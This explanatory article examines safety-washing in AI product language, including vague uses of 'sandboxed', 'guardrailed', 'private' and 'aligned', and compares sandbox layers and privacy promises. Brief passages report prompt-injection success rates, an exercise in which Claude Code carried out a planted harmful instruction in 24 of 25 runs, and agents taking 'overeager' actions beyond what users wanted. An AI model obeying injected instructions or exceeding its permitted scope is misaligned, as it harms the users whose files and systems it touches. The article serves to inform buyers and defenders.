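# Safety-washing in AI product language and the case for standardized security terms

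## What safety-washing is and where the idea came from

Safety-washing means using false, vague or selective claims to present a product or company as safer than the evidence shows. The name comes from "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims, and is now used mostly about artificial intelligence. Much safety-washing relies on single words. For example, a company might write on its product page, "Our assistant runs in a sandboxed environment, keeps your data private and is aligned with your values."

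A buyer learns very little from that sentence, even if every word of it is true. A sandbox is an environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact. The buyer cannot tell whether this one cuts off the internet or only the rest of the disk, or whether anybody has tried to break out of it. "Private" could mean that other customers cannot see the data, or it could make the much stronger promise that the company's own staff cannot see it either. "Aligned" means that an AI system's behaviour fits someone's intentions or values. Every visitor sees the same web page, so "your values" can hardly be literal, and the buyer has to guess whose values the company meant and how it measured the fit.

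Two companies could print this sentence, one with strong protections behind it and one with almost none, and neither would have to lie.

### From hotel towels to AI companies

In 1986 the American environmentalist Jay Westerveld wrote an essay about hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet. The hotels saved on laundry and, as Westerveld noted, often made little other effort to cut waste. He called this greenwashing. Reusing a towel does save water, but the towel cards gave guests too good an opinion of the hotel.

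Animal welfare campaigners made their own version of the term, "humanewashing." Farm Forward's *What is humanewashing?* uses it for packaging and labels that promote an illusion of animal well-being while concealing illness and suffering. This is closer to the AI case because it relies heavily on one comforting adjective on the front of the box.

By the late 2010s, critics of technology companies were using similar words, such as "machinewashing" and "ethics washing". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, uses "ethics-washing" for cases where ethics serves a company's reputation without constraining its decisions. It also draws on earlier research to argue that companies prefer procedural words such as "safety", "trust" and "responsibility" to openly political talk of justice, which can be more disruptive inside an institution.

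The term that caught on comes from *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short essay on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. The essay begins with a two-acre butterfly preserve in California that the oil company Chevron owns, spends little on and has featured in many millions of dollars' worth of television advertising. Scholl worried that because AI alignment research was attracting money and attention, people would gain by making their projects look more helpful to it than they were. Scholl's example was a new company that planned to train AI models to operate every piece of software with a programming interface, and that called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good. Like most buyers, though, Scholl had spoken to nobody at the company and knew its plans only from its website, and admitted this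 in a footnote.

Scholl may not have been the first to use the term. A commenter on *Safetywashing* said that people in AI ethics were already using the term in 2018, mostly on Twitter. Scholl replied that a search before writing had turned up little.

In January 2023 Lizka Vaintrob published a longer essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, and came across Scholl's essay only after drafting it. Vaintrob defined safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company. For example, a company might pick whichever approach to safety suits it best, or show off a safety team that has little power. Vaintrob expected people to lose track of what the words mean, help companies they would otherwise avoid, and feel secure when they should not. Companies would also lose a reason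 to do expensive safety work if a label earned them the same approval.

One reader objected to the comparison with greenwashing, arguing that outsiders can look at a company's carbon emissions or its treatment of animals, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. People could therefore use the accusation to attack anyone who favours a different approach. Vaintrob accepted the point but doubted that the right approach to climate or farming is as settled as the reader implied. The objection is a good one against sweeping judgements of a company's whole research strategy, but it is much weaker when the accusation concerns a word like "sandboxed", because whether a program can open a network connection is a matter of fact.

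The word took on a narrower meaning in machine learning research with *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which uses it for misrepresenting capability gains as safety gains. The paper found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability. A developer might, for example, train a bigger model that does better on a safety test simply because it is more capable overall, then announce progress in safety. The reported score may be accurate, but the improvement reflects general capability, and the people misled are mostly other researchers. Someone choosing between two AI assistants needs to know what a product will do with their files, and Scholl and Vaintrob's broader sense of the word is more useful for that.

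The broad sense has continued to widen. AlgoSoc's opinion piece *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applied the term to a whole diplomatic event, the meeting of governments and technology companies at Bletchley Park in Britain. It also criticized the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, for interviewing Elon Musk about what governments should do, citing Musk's safety record at Tesla and Twitter.

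Companies also help to decide what "safety" means. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) did a close reading of 75 safety documents from three makers of general-purpose chatbots. They found that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, their users and governments, and left it unclear who would answer for a failure. The researchers did not test any products, so they cannot show that any protection fell short. They also started from a broad definition of safety that covers inclusion, equitable access and accountability, and most corporate definitions will seem narrow by comparison.

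George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* reports that responsible-AI concepts made up 0.004% of the words in technical documentation from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. This is a cruder measure, and it is weak evidence of neglect because an engineer can describe an excellent filter at length without writing "responsible" or "fair".

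### How it differs from AI washing

AI washing means overstating how much AI a product uses or what that AI can do. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) gives the examples of a company that relabels an ordinary rules-based workflow as "AI-powered" and a service that relies on human workers while advertising full autonomy and "99% accuracy".

AI washing exaggerates a product's AI, while safety-washing exaggerates its safety. A company that sells an old rules-based program as AI is AI washing, even if the program is safe. A company that sells a powerful AI agent as "sandboxed" while giving it free access to the office network is safety-washing, even if it describes the agent's abilities accurately. The two practices can have opposite effects, since AI washing makes a weak product sound powerful and safety-washing often makes a powerful product sound tame.

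The usual victims also differ. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing* treats AI washing as a problem of securities law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, has brought several cases against companies that allegedly misled investors about their use of AI. Much less is known about ordinary customers. *AI-washing* (2025), a study of how consumers judge the practice morally, describes the existing research as very limited.

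The two practices overlap in the marketing of cars. In *Autonowashing*, Dixon (2020) proposed that word for the gap between how companies present vehicle automation and what the systems can do. Overstating the automation is a form of AI washing, but it is also a safety matter, because a driver who believes the car can drive itself has less reason to watch the road. According to a University of Oxford law faculty blog post (2021), the lack of guidance on terms such as "self-driving" has contributed, directly or indirectly, to numerous accidents. Similarly, a buyer who reads that an AI agent is "fully autonomous" may stop checking its work.

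Elsayed's list of AI-washing practices includes publishing an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it, which is at least as much a form of safety-washing.

### Four kinds of claim

In 1991 the marketing scholars Kangun, Carlson and Grove sorted misleading green advertising claims into those that are false, those that leave out important information, and those that are vague or ambiguous. TerraChoice, an environmental marketing consultancy, later added claims that shoppers can't find proof for. Together these categories cover most of the problems in AI product copy too. The examples below are invented. One uses the term "guardrails", which means any measures meant to stop an AI system from producing or doing something unwanted.

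| Kind of claim | What is wrong with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False | The facts contradict it | "Your chats never leave your phone", from an app that sends them to a server |
| Unsupported | The seller lacks the evidence for it | "Our guardrails stop 99% of attacks", from a company that never ran a test |
| Ambiguous | Buyers can read it as promising very different protections | "Private by design", with no further detail |
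| True but selective | It omits a fact that would change the buyer's mind | "We never train on your chats", from a company whose staff read them |

Outright lies may be the smallest part of the problem. In 2007 the consultancy TerraChoice sent research teams into six large chain stores, where they recorded 1,753 environmental claims on 1,018 products. TerraChoice checked the claims against published guidelines, including those of the US Federal Trade Commission, and only one product passed. Trellis' *The Six Sins of Greenwashing*, an article on a sustainability news site, gives the breakdown. About 57% of the claims drew attention to one green feature and ignored other important ones, such as by mentioning the recycled content in paper but not the energy or water used to make it. Another 26% came without accessible proof, and 11% were too vague to understand reliably. Fewer than 1% were false.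 Most of the remainder were irrelevant, such as the claim that a product contains no CFCs, chemicals that had been illegal for years.

There are three reasons to discount these figures somewhat. TerraChoice ran a certification programme, so it stood to gain from finding that nearly everyone else's claims were unreliable. It also counted a claim as unproven if it found no evidence in the shop or on the product's website, although a company can have good evidence that it has never put online. Finally, the figures cover household goods, not software. Still, if AI marketing resembles environmental marketing even loosely, a rule that caught only false statements would miss most misleading claims.

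The columnist at Trellis also doubted that all of this was greenwashing, a term the column reserves for intentional efforts to mislead. Much of it looked like sloppiness. The same doubt applies to AI companies, where the person who writes the product page may never have spoken to the person who built the sandbox. Intent matters a great deal when judging a company, but buyers are no better protected because the copywriter meant well, so safety-washing as defined at the start does not require intent. Misleading claims also hurt careful competitors, whether or not the claims are intentional. Scot Case, the TerraChoice study's principal author, feared that if greenwashing worked, companies that had really improved their products would lose out.

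### Making a claim precise, and making it credible

Each kind of claim needs a different fix. An agreed definition would help with "private by design" but not with the app that secretly sends chats to a server. Three terms come up often in debates about which fix to try.

A threat model is a statement of what is protected, against whom, and under which assumptions. A small lock on a diary may keep out a younger brother, but it won't stop a burglar, who can take the whole diary. A short threat model for the AI assistant might read: "The sandbox protects the files on your computer from code that the assistant writes, provided you have not given the assistant access to those files yourself." A buyer can compare that with a rival's version. A threat model can also cover accidental harm. De and colleagues cite a distinction between security, which is protection from deliberate threats, and safety,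 which is protection from situations likely to cause harm. From a useful threat model, the buyer would also learn whether the sandbox prevents the assistant from deleting a folder by mistake.

A vocabulary standard is a document in which a standards body defines terms, without testing any product. It could require, for example, that a "sandboxed" program have no network access unless the user grants it. Publishing it would not stop anyone from using the word loosely unless a law, a contract or a certifier referred to the definition.

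Certification is a third party's statement that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. According to Faunalytics' *The Role Of Humanewashing In Grocery Stores*, meat producers who use the "Certified Humane" logo have agreed to a non-profit's standards, including space requirements for chickens and a ban on unnecessary antibiotics, whereas "humanely raised" has effectively no definition. Yet studies consistently find that Americans do not know what such labels mean, and many animal advocates regard "Certified Humane" itself as humanewashing. A certificate's value depends on its requirements and how well compliance is checked, and shoppers may not be able to judge either.

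People who agree that safety terms are too loose hold four main views about what to do. Some say the law already forbids misleading claims, so regulators and courts should enforce it against AI companies as they would against any other seller. Others want the terms to have fixed meanings, so that "sandboxed" means the same thing on every product page. A third group wants independent bodies to check and certify the claims, because buyers cannot see inside the product. A fourth is less concerned with the wording and wants companies to publish what the product protects, from whom, how they tested it and where it is known to fail.

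## What "sandboxed" and "guardrailed" can mean

All four views depend on what vendors can truthfully claim with a word like "sandboxed". Engineers use it for setups that vary widely in strength, and "guardrailed" is even less precise.

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant a spreadsheet of last year's sales and asks which products lost money. The assistant writes and runs a short program to find out. The program might contain a bug that deletes files, or someone might have hidden instructions in the spreadsheet that trick the assistant into writing something harmful. Running the program in a sandbox doesn't make it safe. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*, a teaching chapter for programmers, compares a sandbox to a contract that covers the limits on the program, the components that enforce them, and what could happen if one of those components fails.

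In AI research, "sandbox" sometimes means a simulation, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov point out in *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026). A language model makes up a plausible result for each action the agent takes, and none of the actions are carried out. Such a simulation is useful for testing an agent, but it offers no protection once the agent is working on real files.

### Building a sandbox step by step

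The simplest option is to run the assistant's program as an ordinary process. A process has its own memory, so it can't overwrite another program's data by accident. But it normally has all the permissions of the user who started it, so it can open that user's documents and go online. This hardly counts as a sandbox, yet TanStack, which makes tools for programmers, offers "local process" as a provider for its sandbox feature, though it labels the isolation "none" and reserves the option for trusted code.

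Process limits take some of those powers away. To open a file or contact a website, a program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the operator can set the kernel to refuse certain requests. The operator can also cap memory and processor time so that a runaway program doesn't freeze the machine. But the program still shares the kernel with everything else on the computer, so a flaw in the kernel could let it bypass the limits. The program may also keep using a file or connection that was open before the limits took effect.

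A container gives a group of processes a restricted view of the machine, with its own files and network settings. Most ordinary software runs in a container without changes, which helps explain why containers are so common. But programs in a container still use the host computer's kernel. Software such as gVisor reduces this exposure by handling most of a program's requests itself, so fewer reach the host's kernel.

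A virtual machine runs its own complete operating system, including the kernel. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. A program that takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine still has to get through the software that runs the machine before it reaches the host. That software can have flaws too, and people often weaken the separation for convenience by sharing a folder or clipboard with the host.

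A sandbox's safety depends on what the assistant can reach outside it as well as on how strong the isolation is. To work on a sales spreadsheet, for example, the assistant needs access to a folder containing it. If the operator gives it write access to the original folder, a buggy program can delete a year of sales records, however strong the virtual machine is. Giving the assistant a copy would prevent this.

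Network access matters at least as much. If the sandbox has an open internet connection, the program can send the spreadsheet to a stranger without escaping it. The operator can switch the connection off or allow only certain sites, but the program may still be able to upload the spreadsheet to an approved site.

Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, let an assistant act on things outside the sandbox. An assistant with the key to a company's customer database may be able to delete customer records, however well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on. Some products keep the key outside the sandbox and have a separate program attach it to approved requests. The assistant never receives the key, but it can still misuse the access those requests provide.

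Logging doesn't stop anything, but without it nobody can work out what went wrong. Strong isolation can make monitoring harder. Anthropic's office assistant, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine on the customer's desktop. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this isolation also kept out the customers' security software. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

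Even a more specific term than "sandboxed", such as "microVM", can cover products that isolate programs differently. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five sandbox products on the same server, of which one used containers, one used gVisor and three used microVMs. They found clear differences between the three types of isolation, but also among the microVM products. For example, a program inside one microVM product could reach 7 of the 14 sensitive kernel features they checked, while a program inside another could reach 12, one more than in the container product. These counts don't show that the container was safer than the second microVM, because a program that can reach a feature can't necessarily use it to escape.

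The products also varied in how quickly they adopted security fixes for their underlying isolation software, with delays ranging from none to more than 471 days. Outsiders couldn't determine the delay for one cloud service. The researchers declined to give an overall ranking because different operators have different concerns. They looked only at companies that run untrusted code on their own machines. They did not examine whether one customer of a shared service could access another's data, which many buyers of AI assistants would want to know first.

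Sometimes a product's name doesn't specify the type of isolation. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, has a project called Agent Sandbox. Kubernetes' *Build Agents in a Safer Environment* explains that the operator picks the isolation method, which could be gVisor or Kata Containers (a kind of microVM).

Anthropic uses three different kinds of sandbox in its own products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files disappear after the session. Claude Code, a programming agent, runs on the user's own computer. Its sandbox lets it read files but write only inside the project folder, and blocks network access by default. Cowork uses a virtual machine that can access only the folder the user selects and a settings folder.

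Cowork's arrangement has also changed. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, but any failure in the machine made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent out, so that only the code the agent executes still runs in the machine. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls what that code can reach. "Runs in a virtual machine" was a fair description both before and after the change, although it first applied to the whole agent and later only to the code it executes.

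Researchers reported flaws in several sandbox products in 2026, and Anthropic found that its own custom-built software was often weaker than the widely used isolation software underneath it.

### Scoring the layers

In *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a programmer who blogs as georgebuilds complains that one team uses "sandboxed" to mean a container, another a microVM, and a third only a read-only folder. The taxonomy tries to replace the single word with scores. It divides sandboxing into seven layers and rates each for strength, from 0 to 4, and granularity, from 0 to 3.

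*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, the project's scoring guide, defines the strength scores as follows:

- 0 means that nothing enforces a limit.
- 1 means that the program can get around the limit. An example is a setting that directs traffic through a filter but leaves other routes open.
- 2 means that separate software enforces the limit. The program can't get around it from inside, but the operator can change it from outside.
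- 3 means that the kernel enforces the limit, and even the operator can't loosen it during the session.
- 4 means that there is nothing to get around. A program can't send data over a network if its machine has no network connection.

Granularity measures how finely the operator can set the limit. An on/off switch scores 1 and a list of allowed or blocked items scores 2. A score of 3 requires rules checked against each request, such as one that lets the agent read a record but not delete it.

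The table shows the scores for E2B, a company that sells sandboxes for AI agents, and for Claude Code. The first digit is strength and the second is granularity. A dash means the product doesn't address the layer.

| Layer | What it covers | E2B | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | What separates the agent from the host computer | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Resource limits | Whether the agent can exhaust memory, disk or processor time | 4.2 | – |
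| Files | What the agent can read, change and delete | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Network | What the agent can contact | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Credentials | Whether the agent can see passwords and keys | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Actions | Whether the agent can carry out destructive operations | – | 2.3 |
| Logging | Whether people can see what the agent did | 1.1 | 2.2 |

E2B and Claude Code are both "sandboxed", but they offer different protections. E2B has stronger isolation because its agents run in microVMs away from the customer's laptop, each with a fixed share of memory. But it has no rules about what an agent does with the access it has, and it stores keys where the agent can read them. Claude Code has such rules, along with tighter network control and better logs, but it runs on the user's own machine with no cap on resources, so a runaway program could severely slow the whole computer.

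E2B would probably be the better choice for someone mainly worried about the family photos on the same disk. A user who has to give the agent access to a live company system might prefer Claude Code, since isolating the agent's computer doesn't protect a database elsewhere. E2B's product page *Coding agents* describes its sandboxes as "completely isolated from your infrastructure". That reasonably describes where the code runs, but a customer who gives the agent a company password reconnects the sandbox to that infrastructure.

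These scores come from version 1.0 of one author's project, which georgebuilds has marked as pending community review, and nobody should treat them as a security audit. Under the project's scoring guide, any score based only on documents and source code is preliminary. The project includes a small program that people can run inside a sandbox to check the scores, but it can't detect controls outside the sandbox, such as monitoring on the host computer.

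Sources can disagree about what a product's sandbox restricts. In a comparison of coding agents, Pillar Security's *Your AI agent will run untrusted code now what* lists Claude Code as able to read only the folder it is working in. Anthropic describes a sandbox that generally lets the agent read files anywhere but write only inside the workspace. The two accounts may describe different versions or settings, but a buyer who wants to know whether the agent can read files outside its working folder, such as tax returns, gets two different answers.

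Some of the scoring rules are also generous. Every microVM gets a 4 for compute isolation, even though Andronchik and Lokhmakov found large differences between microVM products. The published score reflects the strongest setting a customer could choose, with only a note if that setting is off by default. When two products are combined, georgebuilds uses the higher of their scores at each layer. This assumes the products don't interfere with each other, but Cowork's virtual machine interfered with customers' monitoring software.

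The division into layers is more convincing than the individual numbers. It gives buyers seven fairly plain questions to ask about a product whose page describes it with one adjective, and most sellers should be able to answer them. georgebuilds believes the most common arrangement is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable keys, and calls this a false sense of security. The blog post has no survey showing that this arrangement is the most common, but some products do start with the network open.

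### What customers get by default

The programmer Willison (2026) complains that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. Google and Amazon do document their network settings, and they chose opposite defaults.

Google announced sandboxes for Cloud Run, its service for hosting programs, in July 2026. A program in one of these sandboxes can't make outbound connections unless the developer enables them. Pei and Block explain in *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes* (2026) that it also can't read the service's environment variables, which often hold keys, and that anything it writes goes to temporary storage. The sandboxes share processor time and memory with the service that launches them, so Google charges nothing extra for them.

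A customer who had read only the word "isolated" might be surprised that, according to Google Cloud's *Code execution in Cloud Run*, the sandboxed program can by default read the files of the container that launched it. This lets the program use software already in the container, but a developer who had left a password in one of those files would want to check whether the program could read it. Cloud Run automatically logs when a sandbox starts and stops, but the developer has to set up logging for the program's output. Google also describes Cloud Run as "already sandboxed" before the developer turns sandboxes on, so the same page uses the word for both the isolation of the whole service and the isolation of the untrusted program within it.

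Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Lambda MicroVMs, which give each job its own virtual machine. According to AWS's *Networking*, these machines have access to the public internet by default. Customers can route the traffic through a private network and apply rules there, but they have to set this up. On georgebuilds' scale, an unrestricted network has a strength of 0, however good the virtual machine is. A score based on the strongest available setting would overstate the network protection for anyone who kept the default.

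flyingpenguin's *US Big Tech Agent Code Sandboxes Are Broken* offers an explanation for the difference. Google treats the code inside as the danger and cuts it off, whereas AWS promotes its machines for running Claude agents, and that arrangement stops working if the machine can't contact Anthropic. This can be only part of the reason, because AWS gives the same open access to all Lambda MicroVMs, whether or not they have anything to do with Claude. Many programs also need the internet for dull reasons such as downloading software. flyingpenguin has a complaint about Google too, which is that the switch is all or nothing, so a developer can't permit one site and refuse the rest.

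In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, the web hosting company Vercel treats network restrictions as part of what "sandbox" means. By that standard, a Lambda MicroVM with its default settings is half a sandbox. The definition suits Vercel, which sells sandboxes with network rules. It is also sensible for a customer whose main fear is leaked data, but a customer who only wants to stop a program from damaging a laptop could do without the network boundary.

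### What "self-hosted" covers

In Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs AI agents for other companies, a "self-hosted" sandbox moves only part of the work to the customer's computers, though the term suggests that the product runs there. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes the steps. The customer creates a session, which Anthropic places in a queue, and a program on the customer's machine collects the job. Claude, which still runs on Anthropic's side, decides what to do and requests an action, such as opening a file. The customer's machine carries out the action and sends the result back to Anthropic.

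Daytona, a sandbox provider that works with the service, says Anthropic keeps the agent loop, the model calls, the event stream and the session history. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes the same split. The customer creates the session and sets the task, but Anthropic chooses each step along the way. flyingpenguin therefore overstates the case when it concludes that the customer pays for the computer while Anthropic decides when it starts and what it works on.

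A company can self-host the sandbox without owning the machine it runs on. *New in Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic's May 2026 announcement, says the sandbox can run with a "managed sandbox provider". It also promises that "files and repositories don't leave" the customer's perimeter, but according to the documentation, the inputs and outputs of each action still go to Anthropic. If the agent opens a contract to summarize it, the text it reads is an output of that action, so Anthropic receives the text even though the file stays where it is. A customer reading the announcement in a hurry could easily think that Anthropic never sees what is in the files.

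Anthropic also offers "self-hosted Claude Managed Agents", which puts the whole service on the customer's infrastructure. Both this name and "self-hosted sandboxes" are accurate, but a buyer could easily confuse them, and Anthropic runs the agent only with self-hosted sandboxes.

### Five things people call guardrails

A sandbox limits what an agent can do. "Guardrails" usually means something that influences what the agent tries to do, but the word can cover almost any safeguard. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* uses it inconsistently in its scoring guide, even though the guide is meant to make security language more precise. The guide lists guardrails among the ways to get an agent to make good decisions and treats them as separate from sandboxing, but it also uses "smart guardrails" for tools that control the network and protect keys, which are two of the taxonomy's own sandbox layers.

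In product copy, "sandboxed" or "guardrailed" could refer to any of at least five things. One is a trained refusal, which means the developer has trained the model so that it tends to turn down certain requests, such as those for help with a break-in. Another is a written instruction that the company places ahead of every conversation, such as "Do not give medical advice." A company that has added only that sentence could call its product guardrailed without lying.

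Training and instructions change what a model is likely to do but don't make any behavior impossible. Anthropic reports that in a test of hidden malicious instructions, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went, the figure was 5–6%. A seller could truthfully quote either figure.

These defences also rely on knowing what the user wants, so they fail when the user has been fooled. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a harmful instruction. Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment, such as blocked files and a closed network, would have stopped it.

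A filter is separate software, often a smaller AI model, that inspects messages or actions and blocks the ones it judges harmful. Claude Code has a mode that approves safer actions automatically, and Anthropic says it catches about 83% of "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted. At that rate, about one in six overeager actions gets through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often Claude is overeager and how much harm results, which could range from an unwanted code comment to deleted files.

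Permission rules are more rigid. They might let an agent read customer records but never delete them. Their strength depends heavily on how they work. A list of forbidden commands gets only 1 out of 4 in the scoring guide, because an agent can often get the same result with a command that isn't on the list. Rules that examine the action itself get a 2.

Finally, a person can approve each action before it happens. This may be the safest arrangement for an attentive expert with few requests to check, but Anthropic found that people paid less attention as the requests piled up. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of the requests they saw, though this doesn't prove carelessness on its own, since most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic responded by adding the sandbox, which let Claude do more without approval and cut the number of requests by 84%. The taxonomy doesn't score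 human approval, because the person, not the product, provides the protection.

### A filter that is 99% right

Filters are the guardrails that most often come with a percentage, which is easy to misread. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, and a chatbot receives one million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful.

The filter blocks 990 of the 1,000 harmful messages and 9,990 (1%) of the 999,000 harmless ones. About 91% of the 10,980 messages it blocks are therefore harmless.

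The company could still advertise the filter as "99% accurate", since it classifies 990,000 of the million messages correctly. But a filter that blocked nothing would correctly allow all 999,000 harmless messages and be 99.9% accurate.

When harmful messages are more common, a larger share of the messages the filter blocks are harmful. If 100,000 of the million are harmful, the same filter misses 1,000 and wrongly blocks 9,000, so about 92% of the messages it blocks are harmful. A buyer therefore needs to know both error rates and roughly how many harmful messages to expect.

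The buyer also needs to know how many harmful messages the company used in its tests, because a small test can't rule out a much higher failure rate. The buyer needs to know which messages they were, too, because a filter might catch 99% of crude requests but far fewer carefully reworded ones. The harm from the misses also matters. If the ten misses were rude jokes, the 9,990 wrongly blocked messages could be the bigger problem. If they were usable instructions for making a poison, most people would accept a good deal of inconvenience to reduce the number of misses.

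## What "private" and "aligned" can mean

A filter has to scan a message before it can block it, and with most chatbots the filter runs on the company's servers. A company that promises both guardrails and privacy therefore needs to explain what it means by "private", since the word can't mean that nothing at the company scans the message.

AI companies nevertheless compete on privacy. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta's new motto* that Meta wants privacy to be a centrepiece of new products such as the assistant Muse. Fried calls this a major shift for a company built on extensive use of customer data.

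### Seven promises behind "private"

The word can stand for at least seven promises, and a company can keep one without making any of the others.

| Promise | Who can still read the data | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the data | The company, its contractors and anyone who can legally demand it | Hardly, without access to the training data |
| No retention | The company's systems while they answer, and anyone watching live | Only with access to the company's storage |
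| No human review | The company's software, including its filters | Only with access to internal records |
| Encryption in transit | The company, which decrypts the data on arrival | Yes, an expert can inspect the connection |
| End-to-end encryption | The people in the conversation, on their own devices | Partly, by studying the app |
| Processing on the device | Anyone who can get into the device | Largely, by watching what the device sends |
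| Processing in verifiable secure hardware | Nobody outside the hardware, if it works as designed | Partly, but the checker has to trust the hardware's maker |

Promises about training, retention and human review restrict what a company does with data it can already read, so outsiders mostly have to take them on trust. The other promises are to keep somebody from reading the data at all, and an expert can test at least part of whether they are kept.

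Constantin's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (September 2026) describes how OpenAI pays people to read users' chats. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that the contractors use anonymized chats to evaluate models, but OpenAI acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible. Even without a name, a chat may identify a user through other details, such as being the only vet on a small island.

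"Zero data retention" sounds like the strongest possible promise about storage. OpenAI offers it to eligible customers of its API, which lets other companies build on its models. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) says in *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System* that the offer is aimed at organizations with sensitive material such as health and financial records.

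Software still scans these customers' sessions for abuse, although no person has to be involved, according to a Ukrainian news article (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів*). OpenAI has also announced a system that looks for misuse across several conversations. Сизов says that it stores no customer data, but also that it records interactions once something triggers it. The system has to keep some information from one conversation to compare it with the next, and customers with secrets should ask what it keeps.

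Anthropic also largely offers zero retention, but in July 2026 it began keeping sessions with its most capable models for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. The change angered some businesses that handle confidential data. Anthropic's reason was safety, so a company may have to weaken its claim to be private in order to strengthen its claim to be safe.

Encryption in transit protects a chat on its way to the company, for example from someone snooping on a café's wifi. End-to-end encryption is much stronger because only the sender and the intended recipient can decrypt the message. This difference was central to the Federal Trade Commission's case against the video-call company Zoom. But when someone writes to a chatbot that runs on a company's servers, the company is effectively the recipient, so even end-to-end encryption won't keep the message from it.

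Processing on the device avoids this problem but relies on less capable models. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) reports that Apple's main on-device language model had about three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. Large commercial models can have trillions.

Secure hardware, which engineers call a trusted execution environment, is meant to let people use the power of a large server without its owner being able to read their data. Knodel and colleagues compare it to a lockbox. The user's device encrypts a question so that only the box can decrypt it. A program inside computes the answer, and the box sends it back encrypted. Some boxes can also produce evidence of which program they are running, but relying on that evidence generally requires trusting the hardware maker or another authority. Researchers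 have repeatedly found ways into such hardware, and some of the attacks have no complete fix.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI began piloting secure hardware with a small group of business customers in November 2026. The model has to read the data to answer, but the promise is that OpenAI can't read it. The article's full headline therefore isn't quite right when it says that OpenAI's models can work on data "without seeing it".

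One product can make several of these promises at once. In the version of Apple's AI features that Knodel and colleagues examined, a request could stay on the phone, go to Apple's secure hardware or, with the user's permission, go to ChatGPT. Apple took unusual care over its own servers, publishing a tamper-proof record of the software they ran and X-raying hardware during assembly. But if a request went to ChatGPT, OpenAI was barred from keeping it or training on it only when the user was not logged in. Otherwise, the user's ordinary ChatGPT settings applied. Apple had not explained what determined where a request went.

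*Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that Apple has since rebuilt Siri around a custom version of Google's Gemini model, again with three tiers of privacy protection. According to Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, the company neither stores nor can access requests to its private cloud, and outside researchers can keep checking this (MacTechNews, *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*). Some features now use Google's servers, and Apple shows users a notice about it (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*). A careful user would want to know whether every promise about Apple's servers also applies to Google's.

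### When an assistant reads encrypted messages

An AI assistant that summarizes a group chat has to read the chat. Knodel and colleagues asked when a messaging app with such an assistant can still be called end-to-end encrypted.

Under a strict definition of "private", nobody except the sender and the intended recipients may learn anything about a message, not even its first letter or whether it contains a particular word. This applies to the company that carries the message too. A summary gets the same protection as the message because it reveals part of the contents.

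An assistant on a company's servers can't do anything useful with an encrypted message, so a participant's phone has to send it a readable copy. This doesn't break the encryption, which never stopped recipients from sharing what they receive. But people usually decide to share a message, whereas an app can forward messages automatically. If it forwarded all of them, the encryption would hide almost nothing from the company, even though it still worked as designed.

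Knodel and colleagues reject training a model on people's conversations if others can use the model. Models sometimes repeat passages of their training text almost word for word, so a stranger could read part of someone's conversation.

They are more open to an assistant that only answers requests, preferably on the user's own device. If the messages are processed elsewhere, they set two conditions. No outsider may be able to see or use the messages without breaking the encryption, and a user's messages may be used only to answer that user's requests. A company that counted how many users had asked for help with a divorce would fail the second condition, even if no employee had read a message.

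They also recommend that apps leave assistants off until a user turns them on, and that a company not claim end-to-end encryption without qualification if outsiders use message content by default. Consent is awkward in a group chat, because if one of ten friends asks a server-based assistant for a summary, the assistant processes the other nine people's messages.

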